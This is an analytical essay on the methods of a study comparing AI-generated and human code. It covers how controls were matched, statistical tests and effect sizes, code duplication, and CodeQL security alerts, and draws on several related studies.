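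Mao and colleagues therefore compare AI code with human code from the same repository. They changed most of their other rules between April and July, which helps explain why some findings about length, duplication and security warnings also changed.

### The April rule: two random files

The April version compared each AI-involved file with up to two random files from the same repository, in the same language and, where possible, within 20% of its length. Using the same repository removes differences between projects, such as house style and subject matter. Matching the language matters because Java, for instance, usually needs more lines than Python for the same task. Matching length matters because a longer file has more of almost everything, from loops to warnings.

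Random choice stops researchers from picking convenient examples, but it can pair a payment page with a list of country codes. The rule also set no date limit, so a control could contain unlabelled AI code.

Some of the controls must have missed the length target. AI-involved files averaged 257 lines and the controls 193. If every control had been within 20% of the length of its matched AI-involved file, the controls would have averaged at least about 205 lines.

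Researchers can check for this kind of failure by comparing the two groups after matching. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) paired 90 Java projects that used AI tools with 90 that showed no sign of them. Four of the six characteristics used for matching were well balanced afterwards, but project size and number of commits still differed a little, so the analysis adjusted for both.

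### The July rule: older, nearby code of similar length

The July version matches functions with functions and files with files. It keeps the requirement for the same repository and language, and adds or tightens several others:

- The control must date from before the first AI-involved commit seen in the repository. This lowers the risk of hidden AI code, but it makes the controls older than the code they're compared with.
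- It must come from a stable period in the project's history, because early code is often rough or follows conventions that the project later drops. This tends to exclude projects that grew a lot after their programmers started using AI.
- The search starts in the AI code's own folder and moves outwards, so that a payment function is more likely to be compared with other payment code. In a small folder, though, all the candidates may be one person's work and reflect that person's habits.
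- The control must be within 20% of the AI code's length, or up to twice as long if the AI code has five lines or fewer. This prevents comparisons between long and short code, but hides differences in length itself.
- If too few candidates meet the length limit, the researchers take the closest in length. This saves AI code that would otherwise have no control, at the price of some poor matches.

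A stable period is an unbroken run of at least two commits in which the project always has at least 80% of its final number of source files, and that number varies by no more than 20% of the final figure across the run. Mao and colleagues count lines of code instead when they can't use the number of files.

Suppose a shop's software ends up with 200 source files. A stable period must have at least 160 files throughout, and the count can't vary by more than 40. If the project had 170 to 190 files during the year before its first AI comment, that year qualifies. To match a 30-line function by ChatGPT in the checkout folder, the researchers would search that folder for human functions of 24 to 36 lines from that year, then try nearby folders. But if the project had never had more than 120 files by the time the first AI comment appeared, it would have no stable period to take human code from.

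This procedure matched 36,855 functions and other small units to 65,391 controls, and 7,471 whole files to 15,424 controls. It excluded about 14% of the AI units and 24% of the AI files because they had no match. Many of these probably came from projects that used AI from the start, so the July results describe AI code added to established projects better than AI code in new ones. The file counts are also slightly inconsistent. With at most two controls each, 7,471 files could have no more than 14,942 controls, and Mao and colleagues don't explain the other 482.

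The length limit affects other results besides length. If ChatGPT takes 30 lines for a job that a person would do in 20, the July rule pairs its function with a 30-line human function, which probably does a bigger job. The difference in length disappears, and the human function may look more complex only because it does more. So if AI and human functions are about equally long in the July version, that is partly because of how the human ones were chosen.

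### Hidden AI code or older code

Human code from the same months as the AI code may include some written with AI help. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) found that at least 5% of the 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in a public dataset disclosed help from a coding agent. The true share is probably higher, since this counts only disclosed use.

Hidden AI code among the controls makes the two groups look more alike, just as mislabelled human code in the AI group does. If *e* is the share of the AI group that is really human-written, and *h* is the share of the controls that is really AI-written, then

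measured difference = (1 − *e* − *h*) × true difference.

This assumes that the mislabelled code resembles the rest of its true group. With the July version's 13% error for functions and 5% hidden AI code, a true difference of 10 lines would appear as 8.2. If the hidden share were 29%, as Daniotti and colleagues estimated for Python functions by American programmers, it would appear as 5.8. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which compares 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 human ones, argues for this reason that its reported differences are probably underestimates.

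Using older controls reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The July cutoff is the date of the first AI commit that the comment search found, and a programmer may have used Copilot for two years without saying so before crediting ChatGPT in a comment. A fixed date before these tools became common would be safer. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) takes its human solutions from a 2021 collection of programming contest entries for this reason, but notes that even entries that old may have been written with AI help.

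Older controls introduce a different error, called confounding by time. Suppose a project's human controls date from 2022 and its AI code from 2024, and in 2023 the team started using an automatic formatter that adds blank lines between functions. The AI code will have more blank lines than the controls, but it would have had them even if people had written all of it. New language features, stricter security checks and staff changes can create false differences in the same way.

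The stable-period rule could make this problem worse when researchers compare later edits. Under this rule, they choose human code from times when the project's size was fairly steady, while the AI code can come from a busy period of growth. People may then edit the AI code more often because they were changing everything more often.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares AI-assisted programming sessions with sessions from before AI tools. In 401 AI-assisted sessions at a software company, each commit was about 77% as large as the one before. In 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, the figure was 86%, so human programmers slow down in much the same way. Without this comparison, the decline might have looked like a limit of AI tools. The data can't show whether the remaining gap comes from AI or from the difference in era.

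One way to look for such drift is to repeat the comparison using only the controls from the same period. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, 238 of the 567 human pull requests were from the same weeks as the AI ones. Maintainers accepted 87% of these and 91% of the full human sample, which the study treats as consistent. But they accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests, so using only the same-period controls reduces the gap between human and AI work from about 7 points to 3. With only 238 pull requests, that drop could be chance, but it still shows that a modest change over time can account for much of a small difference.

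Tran and colleagues can compare AI and human code from the same month because Google's authoring logs record which code people typed themselves. They therefore don't need to rely on old code to keep unidentified AI code out of the human sample.

### Following projects through time

Researchers can also account for time by measuring how projects change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The researchers used each project's age and recent activity to estimate how likely it was to adopt Cursor. They then matched each adopter with non-adopters that had about the same likelihood and the same main programming language.

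Hao He and colleagues estimated that adopting Cursor raised the number of static analysis warnings by about 30%. They used a method called difference-in-differences. If warnings rise by 50 in a project that adopts Cursor and by 35 over the same months in similar projects that don't, the 35 is the general trend and the other 15 is the estimated effect of Cursor.

The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. Nobody can observe that directly, but the researchers checked the months before adoption and found no significant sign that the groups' trends were already diverging. Some of the comparison projects probably used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the estimate compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with programming without AI.

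*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses a much shorter interval, running static analysis on the code immediately before and after each AI-written commit in more than 6,000 repositories. Almost nothing else can change in between, so any new warning comes from that commit. But this comparison alone doesn't show how many warnings a person would have added making the same change.

Neither method would answer all of Mao's questions. Difference-in-differences describes whole projects, which can mix AI and human code, and a newly written function has no earlier version to compare it with. Researchers still need human functions as controls to find out whether AI functions are longer or more deeply nested.

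### Could the difference be chance?

Even two random samples of human code would differ slightly by chance. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no real difference. Mao and colleagues call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Some of their tables give p-values of 0.000, which are small probabilities rounded to zero.

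Even a small difference can have a small p-value. In the April version, AI functions averaged 0.761 return statements (instructions that hand back a result) and human functions averaged 0.746. The p-value is 0.001, but the difference is only 2%, which a programmer would be unlikely to notice.

For commits, Mao and colleagues also use paired tests, which compare each piece of AI code with its own control. This prevents a project with unusually long or heavily edited code from distorting the result, because both members of a pair come from that project. Take five pairs in which the AI code received 6, 4 and 3 more edits than its control in three cases, and 1 and 2 fewer in the others. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test orders the differences by size, ignoring their direction:

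| Difference (AI minus human) | −1 | −2 | +3 | +4 | +6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The ranks of the positive differences add up to 12 and those of the negative ones to 3. The test then calculates how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven. With only five pairs, that would happen quite often.

The same ranks also give a measure of size, the rank-biserial correlation, which the July version reports. It is the positive total minus the negative total, divided by the sum of all the ranks:

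(12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6.

The result is 1 if the AI code has more edits in every pair, −1 if it has fewer in every pair, and 0 if the two sides balance. An extreme value has little influence, because a difference of 6,000 edits would get the same rank as a difference of 6.

This measure can mislead when most pairs are tied. Suppose that nobody edited either piece of code in 950 of 1,000 pairs, while the AI code had more edits in 40 and the human code had more in 10. The usual form of the test discards ties, so if the differences are of similar size, the correlation is (40 − 10) / 50 = 0.6, even though 95% of the pairs show no difference. This matters for the Mao study because most code in its sample had no later edits.

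Another problem is that running many tests produces false alarms. In 100 comparisons with no real difference, about five will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Mao and colleagues examine more than 50 measures of the code alone. For their paired commit results, they report q-values, which are p-values adjusted for the number of tests. If researchers accept every result with a q-value below 0.05, they can expect about 5% of the accepted results to be false alarms. A common way to calculate a q-value is to multiply the p-value by the number of tests and divide by its rank, counting from the smallest p-value. A p-value of 0.02 that ranks tenth out of 50 becomes a q-value of 0.02 × 50 / 10 = 0.10, which is no longer significant.

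The April version ran the paired tests separately for the first and second control, and the results sometimes differed. For the number of edits within seven days, the q-value was 0.040 with the first control and 0.450 with the second. This is weak evidence because the result depends on which of two random files the researchers use.

All these tests also treat each pair as independent. Thirty functions from one ChatGPT session are more like one observation than thirty, so the true uncertainty is greater than the p-values and q-values reflect. Neither corrects for poorly chosen controls. If the human code is older and style has changed, a larger sample will make the false difference more significant.

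### How large is the difference?

The April tables measure the size of many differences with Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (AI average − human average) / pooled standard deviation.

The standard deviation describes how widely values spread around their average, and the pooled version combines the spread of the two groups. A *d* of 0.5 means the groups' averages are half a pooled standard deviation apart. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) uses height as an example, where the difference between 15- and 16-year-old girls is small and the difference between 13- and 18-year-old girls is large.

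Two rows of the April tables, the counts of operators and tokens in each function, show how *d* behaves. Operators are symbols such as + and =, and tokens are the separate words, numbers and symbols in the code.

| Per function | AI average (standard deviation) | Human average (standard deviation) | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct operators | 8.79 (4.72) | 6.09 (5.80) | 0.489 |
| Tokens | 122.49 (333.59) | 94.75 (3,681.62) | 0.009 |

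For distinct operators, the averages differ by 2.70. The pooled standard deviation is about 5.52, closer to the human figure because the sample has more human functions. Dividing gives

2.70 / 5.52 = 0.489,

which is close to a medium difference. For tokens, the averages differ by 27.74, so AI functions are 29% longer by this measure. But the pooled standard deviation is about 3,130, and

27.74 / 3,130 = 0.009.

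By the usual convention, this is no difference worth mentioning.

The cause is the human standard deviation, which is 39 times the human average. Ordinary variation between functions can't make it that large, but a few enormous functions can, because the calculation squares each function's distance from the average. Mao and colleagues note that the human sample contains a small number of extremely large functions. The number of statements (individual instructions) in human functions has a standard deviation of only 16.5, so these very large functions are probably long lists of data or machine-generated code rather than code a person typed. The count of distinct operators doesn't have this problem because a programming language has a limited number of operators.

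A single extreme outlier can shrink *d* from a large value to almost zero. Suppose 1,000 AI functions average 120 tokens and 1,000 human functions average 90, both with a standard deviation of 30, so *d* is 1. Replacing one typical human function with a data table of 20,000 tokens raises the human average to about 110 and the pooled standard deviation to about 446, and *d* falls to 0.02.

So a *d* of 0.009 doesn't show that typical AI and human functions have similar numbers of tokens. The median, the middle value when functions are sorted by length, is a better guide because a few very long functions barely change it. In the April version, the median AI function was longer than the median human one on a closely related count.

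Replacing *d* with Glass's delta would not help here. *PERMUTOOLS* (2024) describes Glass's delta as an option when two groups have very different spreads. It divides by the standard deviation of the controls alone, and here the controls contain the giants, so the result would be even smaller, at 0.008. Dividing by the AI group's standard deviation instead would give 0.083, which is nine times the published value but still small by the usual convention.

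Cliff's delta compares individual functions instead of averages. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI function has a higher value than a randomly chosen human one, minus the probability that it has a lower value. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing chatbots' brand recommendations, uses Cliff's delta because a few extreme counts can make *d* misleading. The protocol classes values below 0.147 as negligible and values of 0.474 or more as large. In the made-up example, the 20,000-token table could change Cliff's delta by at most 0.002, because it is in only one of every thousand comparisons.

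Tran and colleagues report medians and Cliff's delta for counts such as lines affected per change. At Google, the median AI-written change to C++ code affected 89 lines and the median human one 33, with a Cliff's delta of 0.284. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen AI change is therefore larger than a randomly chosen human one about 64% of the time.

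## Length, complexity, comments and duplication

Mao and colleagues describe code mostly by counting lines, branches, comments, links between classes and duplicated passages. AI and human code are similar on most of these counts. The clearest exception is duplication, which in the July version is about twice as common in human code as in AI code.

### What the measures count

This class from a shop's software illustrates the main measures:

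```python
class Order:
    # Add up the order and apply any member discount
    def total(self, items: list[Item], customer: Customer):
        total = 0
        for item in items:
            if item.in_stock:
                total += item.price

        if customer.is_member:
            total *= 0.9
        return total
```

- Length is usually the number of lines. This example has 11: nine lines of code, one comment and one blank line.
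- The comment ratio is the share of lines that are comments, here 1 in 11, or 9%.
- Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent routes through a function. In simple code it equals one plus the number of decision points. The `for` and the two `if` lines make three, so the complexity is 4.
- Nesting depth counts how many loops and conditions are inside one another. The first `if` is inside the `for`, so the depth is 2.
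- Coupling is the number of other classes that a class depends on. `Order` uses `Item` and `Customer`, so its coupling is 2.

Length, complexity, comments and duplication don't measure quality directly. For example, a function that calculates sales tax may need a complexity of 15 because the tax rules have many exceptions.

Researchers measure duplication with a clone detector, a program that searches for matching passages above a minimum length. A Type-1 clone is an exact copy apart from spacing and comments. A Type-2 clone also has different names, such as `product` for `item`, and a Type-3 clone has some lines added, changed or removed. A Type-4 clone does the same job with different code. For example, `sum(item.price for item in items if item.in_stock)` is a Type-4 clone of the loop above. Detectors that compare text easily find exact copies but usually miss Type-4 clones.

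### April and July side by side

| Measure | April: AI | April: human | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per file | 256.57 | 192.68 | No reliable difference in length |
| Comment ratio | 18.01% | 17.96% | More comments in AI code |
| Statements per function | 8.20 | 5.59 | Small difference at most |
| Cyclomatic complexity per function | 2.62 | 2.47 | Small difference at most |
| Deepest nesting per function | 0.787 | 0.582 | Small difference at most |
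| Duplicated lines | 18.69% | 25.89% | 14.29% in AI code, 27.57% in human code |

Mao and colleagues calculated Cohen's *d* for 64 measures of AI and human code, and only three reached 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. These results give little support to their conclusion in April that AI code was more verbose and more layered than human code.

The three measures are the number of distinct operators, the share of tokens that are names or values, and lexical density, which is the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number. Names and values made up 35.9% of tokens in AI functions and 23.5% in human ones. Lexical density averaged 0.53 for AI functions and 0.69 for human ones, which Mao and colleagues took as a sign that AI tools spell out what people write compactly. But lexical density tends to fall as a function gets longer, because the same names and symbols recur. The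 short example above uses `total` five times. The typical AI function in April was longer than the typical human one, so its density would probably have been lower whoever had written it.

The April averages also seem inconsistent about where the extra length was. AI-involved files had fewer functions than human files, 6.62 against 11.67. Their functions had fewer elements in the parsed code but more statements. The few enormous human functions in the sample could explain this. For example, a list of 10,000 postcodes is a single statement with at least 10,000 elements.

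### Why neither version settles the question of length

Mao and colleagues matched human code to AI code by length, so neither version of the paper shows how much longer AI code naturally is. The April gap of 64 lines per file is the difference that the matching failed to remove, and the July result mainly confirms that stricter matching worked.

To find out whether AI code is longer than human code, researchers would have to compare code that does the same job, without restricting its length. Repositories rarely contain both a human-written and an AI-written version of the same function, but researchers can create such pairs in a laboratory.

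### Shorter functions in the laboratory

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, started with about 507,000 human-written Python and Java functions from GitHub. For each function, they collected new versions that ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from the programmer's description and the function's first line, which gives its name and inputs.

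The AI functions were much shorter than the human ones. In Python, human functions averaged 12.72 lines, compared with 6.89 for ChatGPT, 5.16 for DeepSeek-Coder and 4.47 for Qwen. Average cyclomatic complexity was 3.97 for human functions and between 1.84 and 2.47 for the AI functions, depending on the model. The results for Java were similar. Mao and colleagues contrast these large differences with the small ones they found in real projects.

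The two results conflict less than they appear to. In Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, the same researchers extended the work to 787,562 functions by adding the language C. They report that complexity measures carry little signal once size is controlled for. Their averages illustrate this. Subtracting one from the complexity gives the number of decision points, and dividing that by the number of lines gives the rate of branching:

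| Language | Lines: human | Lines: AI | Decision points per line: human | Decision points per line: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.76 | 6.56 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Java | 14.09 | 7.80 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| C | 26.41 | 11.36 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

AI and human code have about the same number of branches per line, so most of the difference in complexity seen in the laboratory comes from a difference in length. Mao and colleagues removed that difference by matching AI and human code on length. Matching the laboratory functions in the same way would probably have shown small differences in complexity there too.

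The difference in length may partly reflect that the programmer knew much more than the model about what each function had to do. Improta and colleagues argue that their paired design isolates the effect of authorship, because both versions of a function do the same job. But the models saw nothing of the project except a description of the function, which averaged only about 25 tokens in Python and Java. Suppose the description for a shop's function is "add up the order". The programmer knows that one supplier sends prices as text and that some old orders have no customer, and writes code for both cases. A model that has only the description would leave them out.

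Improta and colleagues suspect that the models left out error handling, input checks and code for unusual cases. Anyone using such a function in a real project would have to add these or ask the model to, making the function longer. The laboratory figures come from first answers to brief requests, so they are a poor guide to the length of AI code that people keep.

The results also depend on the model. The ChatGPT version used for Python and Java was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. When Improta and colleagues gave 2,000 of the same tasks to gpt-oss-20B, a later OpenAI model, it wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5 Turbo in both languages. In C, gpt-oss-20B's functions had an average complexity of 4.68, much closer to the human figure of 5.97 than DeepSeek-Coder's 1.99. Figures for the same model also differ between papers. Qwen's Python functions average 4.47 lines in the 2025 paper and 7.23 in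 the 2026 one. Human functions are longer than any model's in both papers, but how much longer is uncertain.

### The comment that put the code in the sample

The way Mao and colleagues selected AI code weakens the July finding that it has more comments. They found every piece through a comment, so each was certain to have at least one nearby, whereas the human code used for comparison could have none.

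One extra comment can greatly increase the comment ratio of a short function. Suppose people and AI tools both write one comment line in a typical 20-line function, a ratio of 5%. If a programmer adds "Written by ChatGPT" as a comment to the AI function, its ratio nearly doubles, to 9.5% (two lines out of 21). In a 250-line file with 45 comment lines, the same addition raises the ratio only from 18.0% to 18.3%. This could explain why the difference appeared only in July, when most of the AI units were functions.

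Leaving the comment that credits ChatGPT out of the count would remove only part of the bias. Programmers who write such a comment may write more comments in general, and they may add others to explain code they didn't write. A better comparison would also require each human-written control to have at least one comment.

AI tools may still comment more than people do, since chatbots often explain their code line by line. The laboratory studies can't settle this, because their line counts exclude comments and the researchers removed some comments when cleaning up the models' output.

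### Classes in C++, Java and Python

The April version also compares class design in three languages. Besides coupling, it measures the total complexity of a class's functions and its depth of inheritance, meaning how many levels of more general classes it builds on.

| Average per class (April) | Total complexity | Inheritance depth | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++: AI | 15.79 | 0.209 | 1.22 |
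| C++: human | 31.52 | 0.507 | 4.60 |
| Java: AI | 15.99 | 1.29 | 4.29 |
| Java: human | 15.14 | 1.30 | 5.00 |
| Python: AI | 10.06 | 1.27 | 1.94 |
| Python: human | 10.71 | 1.14 | 2.10 |

Human-written and AI-generated classes are similar in Java and Python, but in C++ the human-written classes have twice the total complexity and nearly four times the coupling. Mao and colleagues suggest that AI tools follow standard designs well, as in Java, but differ from human practice in languages where programmers often build deep structures of connected classes.

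The C++ gap could also come from the tasks people give AI tools. A self-contained class that reads a settings file is easier to request from ChatGPT than a class in the middle of a large C++ program, which ChatGPT could write only with information about all the classes it connects to. The April controls were random files from the same project, so they would include many of these central classes. Mao and colleagues give no measure of spread for these averages, and a few very large human-written classes could account for much of the difference.

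### Why human code has more duplication

In both versions, human code has more duplicated lines than AI code, and most of the duplication is between files. In April, 24.52% of lines in human files and 17.20% of those in AI-involved files matched lines in another file. Duplication within a single file was below 2% in both groups.

Part of the April gap came from file length. Multiplying the duplicated share by the average length gives about 48 duplicated lines in an AI-involved file and 50 in a human one. Because the AI-involved files were longer, those lines made up a smaller share of them. Length can't explain the July gap, which was wider (13 percentage points, up from 7) even though the two groups were then similar in length.

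The July rule of looking for controls in the same folder as the AI code might have raised the duplication figure for human code. Code in the same folder often does similar jobs, so two files from it are more likely to match than two random files from different parts of the project. For example, a payments folder might contain `pay_by_card` and `pay_by_voucher`, with the second adapted from a copy of the first. If both become controls, the detector finds a clone.

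The change between versions suggests that this effect was modest. Human duplication rose by only 1.7 points, from 25.89% to 27.57%, while AI duplication fell by 4.4 points. The gap therefore widened mostly because AI duplication fell, which would be expected if the April files had mixed AI code with duplicated human code. However, Mao and colleagues changed several rules at once, so another change could have hidden a larger folder effect.

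The number of controls may matter more. Mao and colleagues report clones separately for AI and human code, which suggests that they searched for matches within each group. If a project has one AI function and two human controls, only the controls have another function in their group to match. If some of these pairs were clones, human code would appear to have more duplication even if people and AI tools copied equally often. Mao and colleagues repeated the July comparison with one control per sample, which removes this imbalance.

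Even with a control, searching for duplicates only within each group would miss much of the AI tools' copying. Both people and AI tools copy mostly from human code when they copy within a project, and the original may be in the human group but not in the AI group. The AI sample can also include several versions of the same file, which would look like clones and make AI duplication seem higher. Human code had more duplication under two quite different sets of rules, so the direction of the result is fairly credible, but the twofold difference is much less certain.

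AI tools can repeat existing work even when the duplication figure is low. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), a study of pull requests by coding agents, starts from the expectation that AI tools tend to produce Type-4 clones, which do the same thing as existing code but are written differently, whereas people often copy and paste. If a project already has a function that adds up an order and ChatGPT writes another in different words, the project has two functions to maintain, but a detector that compares text would find no duplication.

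Human code had the higher duplication figure in April, which is evidence of more copying and usually a disadvantage. Mao and colleagues interpreted the April figures as evidence that people reuse code more systematically, but the best form of reuse leaves no duplicate. If ten files call one shared `order_total` function, the code for adding up an order exists only once. Copying that code into all ten files would raise the duplication figure, and a programmer who later changed the discount would have to find every copy.

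### Similarity in 50 long-lived projects

If AI tools keep producing the same solutions, code within a project should become more alike as people use them more. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 25 Java and 25 Python projects that began before 2021, had at least 1,000 commits and later showed traces of coding agents. It compared versions of each project from 2021, before ChatGPT; from 2024, when programmers may have used AI assistance; and from 2026, after agents had appeared in the projects.

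For each function, they searched the same project for the 20 most similar functions and scored each pair. Two language models trained to recognise Type-4 clones estimated how similar the functions were in what they did, and a third measure compared their wording and syntax. For 2024 and 2026, they included only functions added since the previous copy.

The results showed no consistent rise in similarity. In Java, one of the two models gave significantly lower similarity scores for 2024 and 2026 than for 2021, and similarity in wording and structure also fell. In Python, no change was statistically significant.

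However, the 2021 copies supplied about a million functions, while the later copies supplied only about 100,000 and 90,000 new ones. Marchezan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger collection offers more chances to find a close match. The difference in size could have produced the fall in Java and could have hidden a rise in Python.

The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is fairer because the collections were nearly the same size. The Java code hardly changed. In the Python code, wording and structure tended to become more alike, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.51, but the adjusted p-value of 0.063 was just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With only 25 Python projects, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase.

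Marchezan and colleagues also measured the share of duplicated lines across each whole project. The median in Java was 6.4% in 2021, 6.25% in 2024 and 6.35% in 2026. In Python it was 3.35%, 4.3% and 3.55% in the same years. These figures are far below those in the Mao study, partly because Marchezan's team used different detectors and chose well-established projects. The trend within each study is therefore more informative than a comparison of their percentages.

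The examples include close copies from before and after AI tools arrived. In the 2021 copy of doccano, a program for labelling text, a function that deletes labels has almost the same code as a function in another file that deletes comments. A later example, from a sample project for Microsoft's Azure service, has two nearly identical functions that look up a workspace's identifier, one in the main code and the other in the tests.

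Complexity barely changed over the period. The density of code smells, patterns that suggest code will be hard to maintain, was 7.3% lower in 2026 than in 2021, and the estimated effort to fix maintainability problems was 11% lower. Marchezan and colleagues don't attribute these improvements to AI. They had no comparison group of projects without agents and didn't know which functions AI tools had written. Their results make a dramatic change in established projects unlikely, but can't separate the effect of AI from that of five years of ordinary maintenance.

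### Do programmers edit away the differences?

Mao and colleagues suggest that AI code in real projects resembles human code because programmers edit it to fit. This is plausible, since renaming variables, adding missing checks and calling the project's own code would all make a function more like the code around it.

But the same result could arise with little editing. Programmers may keep the answers that suit the project and discard the rest. They may also paste some of the project's code into their request, so that the model's answer already follows the project's style. And because the July controls are about as long as the AI code, the two would be similar on many other measurements anyway.

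The duplication result is compatible with programmers editing AI code, since renaming variables and adding checks wouldn't turn new code into a copy of old code. But it suggests a limit to how closely AI code comes to resemble the code around it. The gap in duplication would shrink if programmers routinely replaced AI-written passages with blocks copied from elsewhere in the project.

To test the explanation, researchers would need both the model's original answer and the version the programmer committed. If the original was much shorter or simpler than the project's other code and the committed version wasn't, editing would be the likely cause. Mao and colleagues have only the committed version. Some of the original answers may still be in people's ChatGPT histories, but public repositories don't normally include those.

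## Security warnings and defects

Mao and colleagues also searched AI and human code for security weaknesses and other likely faults. In the paper's April version, AI code had more warnings than human code, and about twice as many serious security warnings. In the July version, AI code had fewer warnings overall than human code, and about as many serious security warnings. Both versions count warnings from CodeQL, which are a poor measure of the number of real vulnerabilities.

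### What CodeQL counts

CodeQL turns source code into a database that records its structure, such as which function calls which and where each value goes. It then runs a set of queries on the database. Each query describes one suspicious pattern, and every match produces an alert. This function from a shop's website could produce three:

```python
def find_order(request):
    discount = 0.1
    number = request.args["number"]
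    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + number)
    print("Order found")
```

Many alerts have a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software weaknesses:

- The function sets `discount` but never uses it. This is CWE-563, an unused value.
- The last line can never run, because the function has already returned. This is CWE-561, dead code.
- Text from a visitor goes straight into a database command. A visitor who enters `1 OR 1=1` as the order number could see every customer's orders. This is CWE-89, SQL injection.

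Three alerts in five lines is a rate of 600 per thousand lines of code (KLOC), but only the SQL injection could help an attacker. Even that alert might be a false alarm if, for instance, another part of the website rejects anything except digits before calling the function.

Unused values and dead code were the two most common categories in the April version, for both AI and human code. Together they made up 41% of the CWE findings in AI code and 48% in human code. CodeQL rates the severity of security alerts by the type of flaw, so the same mistake gets the same rating in a bank's website and a student's exercise.

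CodeQL misses many faults too. It wouldn't detect that a function applies the wrong tax rate, because it has no information about the right one. Schreiber and Tippe point out that it can't find logical flaws or problems that appear only when a program runs.

Their own results show that these counts are easy to misread. They ran CodeQL on 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, collected in February 2024, in which programmers had credited an AI tool. CodeQL produced 13.2 alerts per thousand lines of code, close to the April figure for AI code in the Mao study. About 63% of the alerts were recommendations, such as removing unused code.

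Of the 7,117 files left after removing false matches, 861 (12.1%) had at least one finding with a CWE number. Schreiber and Tippe describe these findings as vulnerabilities, but 57% of those in Copilot's Python code were unused values. They also had no human-written code for comparison, so the 12.1% is not evidence that AI code is better or worse than human code.

The paper's advice on choosing a tool is also unreliable. It suggests Copilot for Python and TypeScript and ChatGPT for JavaScript, based on the number of lines per CWE finding. Dividing the paper's total lines by its total findings reverses the ranking in all three languages. In Python, for example, this gives one finding per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, but the paper reports 1,739 and 399.

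### Why the result reversed

| Alerts per KLOC | April: AI | April: human | July: AI | July: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 12.81 | 11.58 | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-severity security alerts | 0.934 | 0.464 | 0.514 | 0.52 |

AI code had 11% more alerts than human code in April and 26% fewer in July. But the April rate of errors, CodeQL's most serious level for general faults, was almost the same in both groups (0.840 for AI code and 0.846 for human code).

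For high-severity alerts, most of the change between versions came from the AI group, whose rate fell by 45% while the human rate rose by 12%. For all alerts, both groups contributed substantially, with the AI rate falling by 2.77 and the human rate rising by 1.98.

One possible reason for the fall in the AI group is that the July version excluded much of the human code in AI-involved files. Schreiber and Tippe found a median distance of 43 lines between a comment crediting an AI tool and the first security-relevant finding after it. That is longer than most functions, so many of the alerts in a whole-file comparison may be in code that the comment doesn't describe. The exclusion would explain the fall only if the excluded code had more alerts than the code that remained, which could happen if programmers asked ChatGPT for a self-contained calculation and wrote the surrounding database and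 web server code themselves.

Mao and colleagues also excluded AI code that had no suitable human match. If much of the excluded code came from small websites built with ChatGPT from the start, it may have contributed a large share of the serious alerts in April.

The new controls could explain the rise in the human group in several ways:

- The length limit kept out most of the enormous human functions. If these were data lists, they added lines but few alerts. For example, 1,000 lines of ordinary code with 14 alerts have a rate of 14 per KLOC, but adding a 200-line list of postcodes reduces it to 11.7.
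- The July controls are older than the AI code. CodeQL warns about some methods of encryption, for instance, that were common when programmers first used them.
- Controls from the AI code's own folder are more likely to do similar work. If the AI code handles requests from the web, its controls now probably do too, and such code has more ways to trigger a security alert.

Mao and colleagues don't separate the effects of these changes. They could do so by comparing the April files with the July controls, and the July AI code with the April controls.

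The July figures show no sign that serious security alerts are more common in AI code in established projects than in similar human code. The finding that AI code has fewer alerts overall is less certain, because the age of the controls may have made human code look worse. The April finding of twice as many high-severity alerts applies to files that contain some AI code, so it would be misleading to quote it as a fact about what AI tools write.

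### JavaScript, C and other languages

The April averages hide large differences between languages:

| Alerts per KLOC (April) | High-severity: AI | High-severity: human | All alerts: AI | All alerts: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 4.02 | 1.14 | 13.98 | 6.25 |
| TypeScript | 0.078 | 0.794 | 4.92 | 5.68 |
| Python | 0.551 | 0.453 | 18.63 | 21.71 |
| Java | 0.357 | 0.238 | 15.12 | 16.32 |
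| C | 0.904 | 0.420 | 4.95 | 4.28 |
| C++ | 0.053 | 0.049 | 5.64 | 3.88 |
| C# | 0 | 0 | 13.25 | 12.20 |
| Ruby | 0.241 | 1.29 | 0.241 | 1.29 |

The gap was by far the largest in JavaScript, where AI-involved files had more than twice as many alerts as human files and 3.5 times as many high-severity ones. If AI-involved files in the other languages averaged no more than Python's 0.551 high-severity alerts per KLOC, JavaScript accounted for nearly half or more of all high-severity alerts in the AI group. The overall result for April therefore depends heavily on JavaScript.

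TypeScript is JavaScript with added type information, and CodeQL uses the same queries for both. Yet human TypeScript had ten times as many high-severity alerts as AI-involved TypeScript. There is no obvious reason why AI tools would write dangerous JavaScript but unusually safe TypeScript. More likely, the human and AI groups contained different kinds of programs, or a few projects with many alerts dominated the figures.

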